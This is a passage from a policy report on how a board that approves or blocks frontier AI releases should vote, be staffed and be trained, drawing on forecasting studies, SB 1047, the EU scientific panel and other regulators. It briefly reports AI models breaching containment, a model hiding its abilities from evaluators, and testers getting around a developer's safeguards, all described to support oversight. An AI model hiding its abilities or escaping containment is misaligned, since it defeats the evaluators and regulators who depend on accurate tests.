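The board can mistakenly approve a dangerous model or block a safe one, and how often it makes each mistake depends on the voting rule. Suppose each member votes to block a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.2. The table shows the results in two cases: when members judge independently, and when they all follow one shared source half the time, with that source as accurate as a single member.

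| Votes needed to block | Dangerous models blocked (independent) | Safe models blocked (independent) | Dangerous models blocked (shared source half the time) | Safe models blocked (shared source half the time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 99.6% | 26% | 85% | 23% |
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 2% | 80% | 11% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.03% | 58% | 10% |

If members are independent and three votes are enough to block a model, the board catches nearly every dangerous model but also holds back about a quarter of the safe ones. A law requiring seven votes for a decision could have the same effect if it means seven votes to approve a model, because three members could then block it. If it means seven votes to block, more than half of the dangerous models get through.

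The best rule depends partly on how common dangerous models are. If they make up 50 of every 1,000 submitted, moving from five votes to three would catch about 5 more of them and hold back about 230 more safe ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 49 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Many people would say that releasing a model that could help start an epidemic is far worse than that, though this is a judgment about how bad each mistake is rather than about the test.

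A cautious voting rule also does little to correct shared mistakes. When all nine members follow the same source, they vote the same way, so it makes no difference whether the law requires three votes or seven. This is why the three-vote rule in the table catches only 85 percent of dangerous models when members often rely on one source.

### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

These calculations assume a figure such as 70 percent, but experts' actual accuracy has to be measured. Starting in the 1980s, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that, on average, these experts were less accurate than simple rules that projected recent trends, and hardly more accurate on their own subjects than well-read outsiders. Experts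 who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

Starting in 2011, Tetlock's team took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a U.S. intelligence research agency. A small share of the volunteers, whom the team called superforecasters, stayed more accurate than the rest from year to year, and most of them weren't specialists in the subjects they forecast. The evidence that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information is weaker than the often-repeated figure of 30 percent suggests, because the comparison used a prediction market for analysts that may not have reflected the best expert opinion.

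Findings about political forecasters may not apply well to laboratory scientists, who learn fairly quickly whether an experiment has worked. Later studies tested specialists in fields much closer to the board's.

### AI specialists against generalists

In 2022, 169 subject specialists and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored their answers to the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Specialists answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

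Both groups badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. They forecast how well models would do on three written tests and when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Averaged over the four questions, specialists gave the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6 percent and superforecasters 9.7 percent. For the Olympiad question alone, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 percent. The specialists were less wrong, but a board that relied on either group in 2022 would have prepared for much weaker models than the ones that were developed.

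The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The Institute has surveyed a different panel regularly since 2025. Its "experts" are a broad group. Of the 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 were computer scientists, while 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. Respondents predicted the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The best result when the survey opened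 was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, so this time the superforecasters were no more skeptical than the experts. On May 8, before the survey had closed, a model from Anthropic reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Almost all the progress expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

### Forecasts about biological weapons

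The closest match to the disputed test is a set of studies on whether AI can help novices in biology. For one of them, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalists to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. Most participants thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030. The Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 beat 94 percent of the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

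A written test doesn't show what a beginner can do with real equipment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together modeled the production of a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, which ran without some of their usual safety filters. Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2 percent).

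The trial had so few successes that its 95 percent confidence interval was wide, ranging from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. This experiment was far larger and more realistic than the one the nine-member board considered, yet its results would still have been consistent with both the developer's account and the evaluators'.

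In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists to predict the results of a trial of novices' laboratory skills before they came out. The median superforecaster expected 8 percent of the internet group and 16 percent of the AI group to succeed. The median virologist expected 30 and 40 percent, and the biosecurity specialists fell in between. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but were furthest from the actual results, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, the differences between the three groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant, and one trial can't show that virologists are generally poor judges of novices.

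Neither kind of forecaster was consistently accurate across these studies. Biology specialists underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated what beginners could do with it. Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in 2022, but their low estimates in 2025 of how much it would help in the laboratory were the best available. A general habit of expecting little change would explain both of the superforecasters' results, and a board would be taking a risk if it depended on that habit.

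The laboratory finding also became dated quickly. After seeing it, forecasters predicted that only 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations with the 2025 models and found that those models had often given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate. The 7 percent forecast therefore looks low, although better advice may not be enough for someone who has never handled the equipment.

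### Judging without feedback

Tetlock could identify superforecasters because they answered many questions that were settled within months. A board might rule on only a handful of models a year, and it would learn little from the results. If it blocks a model, nobody finds out what would have happened after a release. If it approves one and no disaster follows, the model may have been safe or the public may have been lucky. If each approval carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, ten in a row would still pass without one about 90 percent of the time. At 0.1 percent, the figure would be 99 percent. Ten approvals without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence that a board is careful.

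Good scores on easier questions aren't a reliable substitute for scores on long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks, so choosing the most accurate forecasters wouldn't have favored either the worried or the unworried. Williams found in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk specialists did, and no score yet shows which group was closer.

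The benefit of combining separate judgments is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on knowing who is best. The nine members could each write down an estimate before they met, so that the first confident speaker didn't influence everyone's estimate. They would lose some independence once they started talking, but they would also learn what the others knew. Members with different sources of information would gain the most from this.

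A board could also get some feedback by predicting results it can later check. Before ordering a larger trial of the disputed model, each member could predict how many volunteers would succeed in each group. Over several years, these predictions would show who tended to overestimate novices or underestimate new models. They would test how well members judged capabilities, but not how well they judged the chance that someone would use those capabilities to start an epidemic. When Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the trial results and one another's predictions, their estimates of that chance became much closer together. Nobody knows whether the estimates also became more accurate, and people who have just read the same results and predictions would be expected to agree more either way.

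## Who should sit on the board

A statute needs to specify which kinds of experts sit on the board, because a release decision depends on several kinds of knowledge that one person rarely has. Legislators designing comparable bodies have also disagreed about how many seats to give specialists. California's legislature wanted a board made up mostly of people who knew about AI or weapons, while Britain's Parliament kept doctors and embryo researchers in a minority on the body that licenses their work.

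### Six kinds of knowledge

Expertise is relevant to a release decision if it lets someone answer a factual question behind that decision more accurately than an intelligent outsider who has read the same documents. For example, people who have trained large models can judge whether the version tested for biological-weapons risk, which had no safeguards, is a fair guide to the version customers will get. They also know how easily a user could remove the safeguards from the customer version.

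Testing is a separate skill. Suppose 10 of the 30 volunteers with the model solved the problems, compared with 5 of the 30 with only the internet. A statistician can calculate that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 23 percent of the time. An engineer who builds models may never have designed an experiment with human volunteers.

Biologists can judge whether the harmless planning problems used to test a model resemble the steps at which real attempts to make a weapon fail. Cybersecurity specialists know how easily someone could steal the model, which matters because a thief with a full copy can remove safeguards that a paying customer can't. Both fields concern misuse, but a specialist in one usually isn't an expert in the other.

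People who have regulated other dangerous technologies know how companies present weak evidence and which conditions inspectors can enforce. They have also worked with numerical limits on risk. For example, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that U.S. nuclear regulators require reactor designers to show that the expected frequency of a large core meltdown is less than once in 10,000 years. Lawyers know whether the law allows a conditional approval and what kind of record would survive an appeal.

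The sixth kind is knowledge of the lives a ruling would affect. A nurse who has worked through an epidemic knows how quickly a hospital runs out of staff, and a patients' organization may know which research a delay would hold up. Specialists can get such facts wrong. But the nurse is no more entitled than anyone else to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a statute should specify whether a seat is for knowledge or for representing a group. A better-informed nurse would be a better choice for the first kind of seat, but the group's confidence matters more for the second.

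A board can hire staff who have some of the expertise it needs. The five members of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, have nearly 3,000 employees. But board members still need to know enough about each relevant field to notice when their staff are wrong.

### How outsiders can recognize an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asks how a novice can choose between two specialists who disagree. Goldman counts people as experts on a subject if they have considerably more true beliefs about it than most people do and can use them to answer new questions correctly. A senator voting on a nominee can't check this directly without the knowledge the senator lacks. Goldman describes five kinds of evidence a novice can use instead: the arguments on each side, the number of other specialists who agree, credentials and appraisals by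 other experts, signs of interest or bias, and past record.

All five are weak where AI specialists disagree about severe risk. A senator can't test a claim that a model hid its abilities from evaluators, but can notice that one specialist answers objections while the other ignores them. That is some evidence of who is right, although it may only show who debates better.

Goldman points out that followers who repeat a guru's opinion without judging it add no evidence for it. With AI, how many experts hold a given view also depends on which experts are asked. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that published machine learning researchers give lower estimates of risk than people who work directly on AI safety. Researchers at AI developers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at every cognitive task, much sooner than academics do.

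Credentials are unreliable because no profession licenses people to judge catastrophic risk from AI. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating machine learning publications as a qualification, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Those who knew the concepts tended to see more danger, which may be because the arguments convince people who study them or because people who already worry are more likely to study them. Requiring board members to know the concepts would probably produce a more worried board, but whoever appointed it would not know whether its judgments were more accurate.

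Interests and biases are easier to find, but both sides have them. An engineer may own shares in a developer, while a safety researcher's grants and reputation may depend on the danger being real.

Goldman thinks past record is often the best evidence of who is an expert. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether a predicted eclipse happens. Nobody can yet check predictions of an AI catastrophe this way. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

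Expertise is easier to judge on narrower questions. Statisticians, virologists and penetration testers have records that their colleagues can check, so a statute can sensibly require proven ability in those fields. But experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and whoever appoints the board would do better to include people from both sides than to guess which side is right.

### California's Board of Frontier Models

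The closest legislative model for the nine-member board is in California's SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to test their models for severe risks and put safeguards in place. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

In June 2024, the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted to let a new Frontier Model Division accredit auditors and adjust the computing thresholds that determined which AI models the law covered. The committee's *SB 1047* (2024) explains that the division would then have decided both who had to follow the law and how strictly to enforce it. The committee therefore put a five-member board in charge of the division. The governor would appoint one member each from academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, and each house of the legislature would appoint one more. The committee hoped that a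 mix of perspectives would keep the division's work "fair and free of bias".

None of those five seats required any knowledge of weapons, even though the first harm on the bill's list was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In August, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, changed it after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Calvin, who was a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, reports in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener removed the division because some of them feared too much bureaucracy. An existing state agency took over the division's main duties, still overseen by the board, which grew from five members to nine.

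The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), divided the nine seats among three appointers:

- The governor, with the state Senate's approval, would appoint one member each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
- The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics with expertise in AI.
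- The Senate Rules Committee would appoint two members, for whom the bill set no particular qualification.

This was a clear improvement on the five-member version, but a nuclear physicist could still have filled the weapons seat, leaving nobody on the board who could interpret the disputed biology test. No seat required experience of regulation or law. The legislature wanted to hear from workers' organizations, ethicists and consumer advocates, but it listed them as candidates for a separate 14-member group that would plan a public computing center.

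The bill also barred members from having a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. That would probably have excluded current employees of the largest developers from the industry seat. The seat could have gone to someone from a smaller company, or to a former executive who had sold their shares. Either would know the industry but might not know the newest models.

The board's job was to approve the state agency's regulations and guidance, including thresholds for coverage and rules for auditors. It would not have voted on whether a model could be released. Its nine members might have been well suited to deciding which models the law should cover but unable to judge a particular experiment.

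Newsom's veto isn't good evidence against the board's composition. *SB 53* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a passage in which he agreed that safety protocols were necessary but objected that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The narrower successor bill, SB 53, relied on transparency and dropped the board, so nobody found out how the nine seats would have worked.

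### Europe's sixty scientists

The European Union's AI Act puts specialists and interest groups in separate bodies. It provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models. An Advisory Forum brings in universities, civil society and industry, including small businesses, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*.

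The European Commission invited applications for its scientific panel in June 2025 and appointed 60 members on June 1, 2026. Each country in the EU and the wider European economic area has between one and three members, and at least 80 percent of the panel must come from those countries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The selection must also balance men and women fairly. One member per country fills about half the seats, which leaves room for several specialists in each field. A board of nine would have to choose between representing more countries and covering more subjects.

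Members of the European Commission's scientific panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, rather than for a government or employer. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that they can't work for a provider of AI models or have a contract with one during their term, and that their declarations of interest are public. Most work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on catastrophic risk, for chair.

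The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU. The panel can't restrict a release itself, but after an alert the Commission can demand information from the developer or evaluate the model.

In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. In November, members met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of their initial work on testing, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Commission's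 *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work and mentions no alert.

Europe is a good example of recruiting specialists for their knowledge, but six months of advice can't show how they would handle a binding vote. Recruitment also took almost a year from the call for applications to the appointments, long enough for the leading models to change.

### Keeping a profession in the minority

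Congress went further in limiting specialists when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed on U.S. stock exchanges. Until then, auditors had largely overseen themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, gave the board five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of those two is the chair, that person must not have practiced in the five years before joining.

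The rule ensures that some PCAOB members understand accounts, but that accountants can't outvote the other members. It is also easy to apply, because certification is a matter of record. AI has no equivalent license, so a cap on "AI professionals" would have to define them by their work, such as having trained, tested or sold frontier models.

In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. Under Schedule 1 of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, its chair and deputy chair must never have been registered doctors, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or helped decide to fund such research. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must have one of these backgrounds. The committee that had recommended such a body, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, thought the body's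 main concern would be the public interest rather than medicine or science.

The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) is a better model for a board that decides whether to release an AI system than the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB mostly checks whether auditors have met professional standards, while the HFEA also deals with moral questions on which scientists' views carry no special weight. The HFEA's rules do exclude some able people, since even a doctor who retired decades ago and has no remaining ties to a clinic can't chair it.

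Both laws set a minimum number of professionals as well as a maximum. If a statute only capped the number of AI specialists, the board could end up with none. Places reserved for lay members, meaning people chosen for reasons other than technical expertise in AI, could all go to virologists. Their knowledge would be useful, but a legislature that wanted members of the general public would have to require them explicitly.

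### What the proposals for a UN panel suggest

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, April 2025) suggests a way to get information from companies without giving them votes. Its central committee would have 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government, though former employees would be eligible. Developers and civil society would each have an advisory council that could comment on drafts. Subordinate working groups could include up to three specialists with industry ties.

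Morse and colleagues proposed that the UN Secretary-General's office select the experts and a council of 40 elected member states approve them. They hoped governments would take the panel's reports more seriously if they had some say in who wrote them. A draft UN resolution had instead proposed a 40-member advisory committee whose members would serve as individuals. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly settled on a single panel of 40 experts, also serving as individuals.

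The way Morse and colleagues propose to select members would suit a release board better than the way they propose to handle disagreement. A technical office could screen candidates, an elected body could approve them, and developers could explain their evidence without voting. But the proposal would let dissenting governments add footnotes to a report, which wouldn't help someone who thinks a model should never have been released.

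### The case for an all-technical board

Hastings-Woodhouse makes one of the clearest proposals for a board of specialists with binding power, in the context of a hypothetical U.S. government project to build AGI. Before each major step, the technical staff would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe to use in a particular setting. The board could refuse permission, and it would need more than a simple majority to approve consequential or irreversible steps.

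The best argument for giving every seat to specialists is that one false technical premise can make a safety case fail. Members who can't recognize it have to trust someone who can, and that person may work for the developer. A board of such members would have the legal power to refuse but no independent grounds for using it.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants specialists to have full votes, citing the Manhattan Project. In 1945 the Interim Committee, a government body, considered how to use the atomic bomb against Japan. Four physicists advised it, but they weren't full members and their recommendations weren't binding. A board could similarly ignore specialists who only advised it.

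Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal cites two U.S. nuclear bodies as precedents. The law requires members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to be respected experts in nuclear safety, but the Department of Energy can reject the board's recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes binding decisions, but its founding act doesn't require commissioners to have any particular qualification. Hastings-Woodhouse would combine the Safety Board's expert membership with the NRC's binding power. That may be a good idea, but since neither body has both, they don't show how the combination would work.

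The proposal is also meant to limit the board to technical safety and leave strategic choices to others. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is no clear line between the two, since fear of a foreign rival could affect how much risk members accept. Yet the board would set the acceptable level of risk, a question on which nine engineers have no advantage over anyone else.

Recruitment would be difficult too. Suggested sources of members include CAISI and a few independent research groups, such as METR and FAR.AI. FAR.AI's co-founder, Adam Gleave, already sits on the European panel. If several governments recruit from the same small pool of experts, their boards could repeat one another's mistakes.

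### The case for public and allied seats

Nguyen and colleagues proposed reserving seats for public interest organizations and allied governments on an industry-funded body, partly because they worried about acceptance abroad. A board with legal power has a stronger reason to include such seats. A member from an allied government would give a small say to some of the people abroad who would share the risk of an epidemic but can't vote for Congress. A member from a public interest organization could raise harms that specialists might not think to measure.

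Allied governments would also probably find it easier to accept a release decision if they had taken part in it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a related argument about building AI rather than regulating it. It argues that a frontier AI project led by the United States and its allies could be more legitimate, safer and less prone to misuse than one run by large technology companies or a single state, and that access to advanced chips would encourage other countries to join.

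Reserving a seat for a consumer organization or an allied government doesn't guarantee that its member will represent the people the seat is meant for. Most citizens have never voted for the leaders of a consumer organization, and an allied government may want early access for its own companies. Someone would have to decide which allies qualified, and most of the world's population would still have no member on the board. Foreign nominees would also need access to secret tests of how to make a weapon, and Congress might refuse to allow it. Choosing citizens by lot would avoid dependence on organized groups, but those citizens would also need access to secret tests.

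Seats for non-specialists are most valuable when the board has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If Congress has already set a precise limit, the argument for specialists is stronger.

### Size, appointments and terms

With nine seats and six kinds of knowledge, most fields can have only one member. If the only biologist misreads the test, the other eight members may not notice. A second biologist could catch the mistake but would take a seat from another field. A larger board would solve this problem, but its meetings would be slower and it would have more vacancies to fill. A smaller board would have to rely more on staff, as the NRC does.

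Vacancies can stop a board from working. If a nine-member board needs seven votes to approve a model, three empty seats make approval impossible. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by relying on one Under Secretary. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. The Senate might not confirm nine board members in that time.

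| Body | Voting members | Who appoints them | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Board of Frontier Models (vetoed) | 9 | Governor, 5; Speaker of the Assembly, 2; Senate Rules Committee, 2 | As long as the appointer wishes, up to 8 consecutive years |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 | European Commission | 2 years, renewable |
| PCAOB | 5 | Securities and Exchange Commission | 5 years, staggered |
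| HFEA | No fixed number | Health minister | Up to 3 years at a time |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Up to 5 | President, with Senate approval | 5 years, staggered |

Dividing appointments among several people makes it harder for one politician to control a board, but Congress couldn't copy California's method. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that congressional leaders can't appoint members of a commission that enforces federal law. The president, a court or the head of a department must appoint them. A foreign government couldn't appoint a voting member either. Congress can still require particular qualifications and ask outside bodies to suggest names. For example, the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose members of the nuclear safety board.

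Staggered terms prevent a complete change of membership, but how many seats one president can fill depends on the length of the terms. If nine members serve nine-year terms and one term ends each year, a president can normally fill only four seats in a four-year term, one short of a majority. With six-year terms, three of which end every two years, the same president can fill six. Early resignations would add to either total. All 60 members of the European panel began their terms on the same day, so the Commission could replace them all in 2028 or renew their terms. A new governor of California could have dismissed five members of the Board of Frontier Models at once.

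Congress has often limited how many members of a board can come from one political party. The nuclear safety board can have no more than three of its five members from the same party, and a similar rule for a nine-member board would allow five. This prevents a president from filling a board with party loyalists, but opinions on AI don't follow party lines closely, so a board of five Republicans and four Democrats could still consist entirely of people who think the danger is exaggerated.

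### Two ways to fill the nine seats

The first board below consists entirely of technical specialists. The second adapts the HFEA's rules, so it has a lay chair and deputy, and AI specialists fill at least a third but less than half of the other seven seats. That means three specialists: a model tester, an engineer and a cybersecurity specialist.

| Seat | Technical board | Mixed board |
|---|---|---|
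| Chair | Statistician who designs tests of models | Retired judge |
| Deputy chair | Safety engineer from the nuclear industry | Former drug regulator |
| 3 | Second specialist in testing models | Statistician who designs tests of models |
| 4 | Engineer who has trained large models | Engineer who has trained large models |
| 5 | Cybersecurity specialist | Cybersecurity specialist |
| 6 | Virologist | Virologist |
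| 7 | Biosecurity specialist | Nurse with experience of epidemics |
| 8 | AI safety researcher | Nominee of a patients' organization |
| 9 | Second AI safety researcher | Candidate suggested by allied governments |

The technical board would soon discuss the 23 percent figure. By scientific convention, a difference is significant only if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. Five members might therefore approve the model because the test "found no effect". That would be a mistake, because twice as many volunteers succeeded with the model as without it, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect of that size. Scientists use the convention to avoid announcing false discoveries, but regulators can't use it to decide how cautious to be about an epidemic.

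The specialists could also make the opposite mistake. The virologist and the biosecurity specialist might overestimate what beginners can do, as virologists and biosecurity specialists both did when they predicted the results of the laboratory trial. If the two safety researchers already expected the model to be dangerous, four of the five votes needed to block it could be based on assumptions that none of the four members had questioned.

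On the mixed board, the nurse could point out that hospitals would have little time to respond to an outbreak, and the former regulator could ask which mistake would be harder to reverse. But few members could check the biology. If the judge, the regulator, the nurse and the two nominees all followed the virologist, one person's reading of the test would decide six of the nine votes. If they didn't trust the virologist, they might follow whichever witness spoke most clearly, which could favor the developer, since it can afford very good ones.

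A mixed board may also be tempted to compromise. The patients' nominee and the nurse might both accept letting only vetted laboratories use the model, but their agreement wouldn't make the model harder to steal.

The mixed board is the better choice if Congress doesn't set the acceptable level of risk, because its members are less likely to treat setting that level as a matter of statistics. It would be safer with a second biologist, who could challenge the first before the other members followed the first one's view. Replacing one of the three AI specialists would leave too few of them under the HFEA's limits, so the second biologist would have to replace the judge, the regulator, the nurse or one of the two nominees.

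## Training board members

Members of both the technical board and the mixed board would need training before voting on the disputed model. The virologist may never have written a ruling that a court could overturn, or answered a member of the public who thinks no added risk of an epidemic is acceptable. The retired judge has plenty of practice at both but may not know why a test needs a control group. Even the AI experts' knowledge would soon be out of date. Someone who had carefully studied the laboratory advice that models gave novices in 2025 would have underestimated the 2026 models.

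### What a course would cover

Every member would need to be able to read an evaluation report, and especially to ask how large an effect the test could have missed. In the disputed test, the gap between 10 and 5 successes out of 30 is 16.7 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.333 × 0.667 / 30 + 0.167 × 0.833 / 30) ≈ 0.11

which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 16.7 ± 21.5 points. The results are therefore compatible with anything from the model making volunteers slightly worse to it raising their success rate by 38 points. If the model really does double the success rate, from one in six to one in three, a trial of this size will fail to find a statistically significant difference at least two times out of three. Evaluators would need a little over 100 volunteers in each group for an 80 percent chance of finding one. The nurse and the judge don't have to do this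 arithmetic, but they should know to ask for it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that results in this field carry uncertainty that goes unreported.

Members would also have to learn what the act lets them order and what reasons they must give for their decisions. This may be hardest for the scientists, who can end a paper by calling for more research but would have to rule on the evidence available when they sit on a board. Members could practice by drafting a refusal and having two critics, one playing the developer's lawyer and the other a worried citizen, mark every conclusion that lacks a reason.

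Practice would also help members avoid the errors that groups make. They could predict the results of an old trial before and after discussing it, then check whether the discussion had made them more accurate or only more confident. In another exercise, each member would get a different page of evidence, and the group would learn after its discussion which pages nobody had mentioned.

Training should also cover what to keep secret. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. In the biological-weapons case, the board might publish the size of the difference between the groups, tell only the developer how testers got around its safeguards, and classify the laboratory steps the model helped with most. New members may be tempted to classify everything, because people are rarely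 blamed for disclosing too little, but then the public couldn't examine the board's reasons.

### How nuclear inspectors qualify

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) trains its inspectors in much the same subjects. The NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023) lists four: law and regulatory processes, technical expertise, regulatory practices, and personal and interpersonal effectiveness. Under the NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), staff have 24 months to complete the program. They start with basic training, then qualify in a specialty such as fire protection or cybersecurity. The pass mark for most written exams is 70 percent, and those who fail can study again and retake the exam.

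Most candidates finish by appearing before a panel of at least three people for about two hours. The panel describes situations an inspector might face and asks what the candidate would do. Under the NRC manual, panels should not spend long testing recall of technical facts, and the candidate's immediate supervisor cannot chair. Resident inspectors, who are stationed at a plant, take a practical assessment instead.

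Inspectors must then take refresher courses to stay qualified. The agency also considers whether they need more training whenever it changes its procedures or learns from a recent incident. Inspectors whose qualification has lapsed must catch up before working independently again.

A release board could copy the NRC's training scenarios and refresher courses, but the 24-month program would be too long. Members of the European Union's scientific panel, for example, serve two-year terms, so the training would last their whole term. NRC supervisors can accept earlier experience in place of a requirement if they record their reasons. A similar rule would let a statistician skip the statistics training and spend that time on law.

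The NRC's program, including its exams, applies to inspectors and to the examiners who test reactor operators, but not to the five commissioners who vote. If a board member had to pass an exam before voting, whoever marked it could decide who voted. Congress could instead require members to complete a course before their first vote and have their attendance published, without giving anyone the power to fail them.

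The NRC reviews its inspector training program at least once a year, using panel results and staff comments. These can show whether inspectors learned the material, but not whether the training helps them find more faults.

### Judges who studied economics

Better evidence on whether training changes decisions comes from American courts. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught judges to apply economics to law. Its lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. The course ran eight hours a day for two weeks, according to an early draft by Ash and colleagues. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money, and the organizers paid for the judges' stay at a beachside hotel. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had taken the course.

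*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compared how each judge's decisions changed after the course with the decisions of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Courts assign cases largely at random, so the trained judges heard cases similar to their colleagues'. For about a decade the course had more applicants than places and admitted them in order of application, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. The main analysis left out judges who never attended, because their decisions already differed from those of attendees before the course.

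After the course, appeals judges used more economic language in their opinions, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They also became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labor and environmental agencies. Trial judges became 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison and imposed sentences about 20 percent longer, although the last result was less robust.

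These figures are uncertain. Judges' votes on the agencies had begun to shift in the three years before they took the course, so some may have signed up because they were already turning against regulation. The earlier shift disappears in several other versions of the analysis, but Ash and colleagues can't rule out this explanation. The results for language and for votes on agencies don't hold when the analysis gives more weight to busier courts and years. The method also measures effects only in the first few years after the course, because the judges used for comparison eventually took it too.

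Still, the course very likely had some effect. Judges' language changed along with their votes, but their use of academic legal language did not shift in a similar way. Ash and colleagues also cite an experiment in Brazil in which randomly selected mayors heard the results of policy research and then changed their policies.

The effect on sentencing is the most surprising, because judges seem to have applied what they learned about incentives to criminal law, which the course hardly covered. The increase in prison sentences was 4 points for drug crimes, which wasn't statistically significant, and 8 points for other crimes. The gap could be due to chance, but Friedman used to begin his lectures with the case for legalizing recreational drugs, so judges may have absorbed their teachers' opinions along with their methods.

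### Learning a conclusion without learning the method

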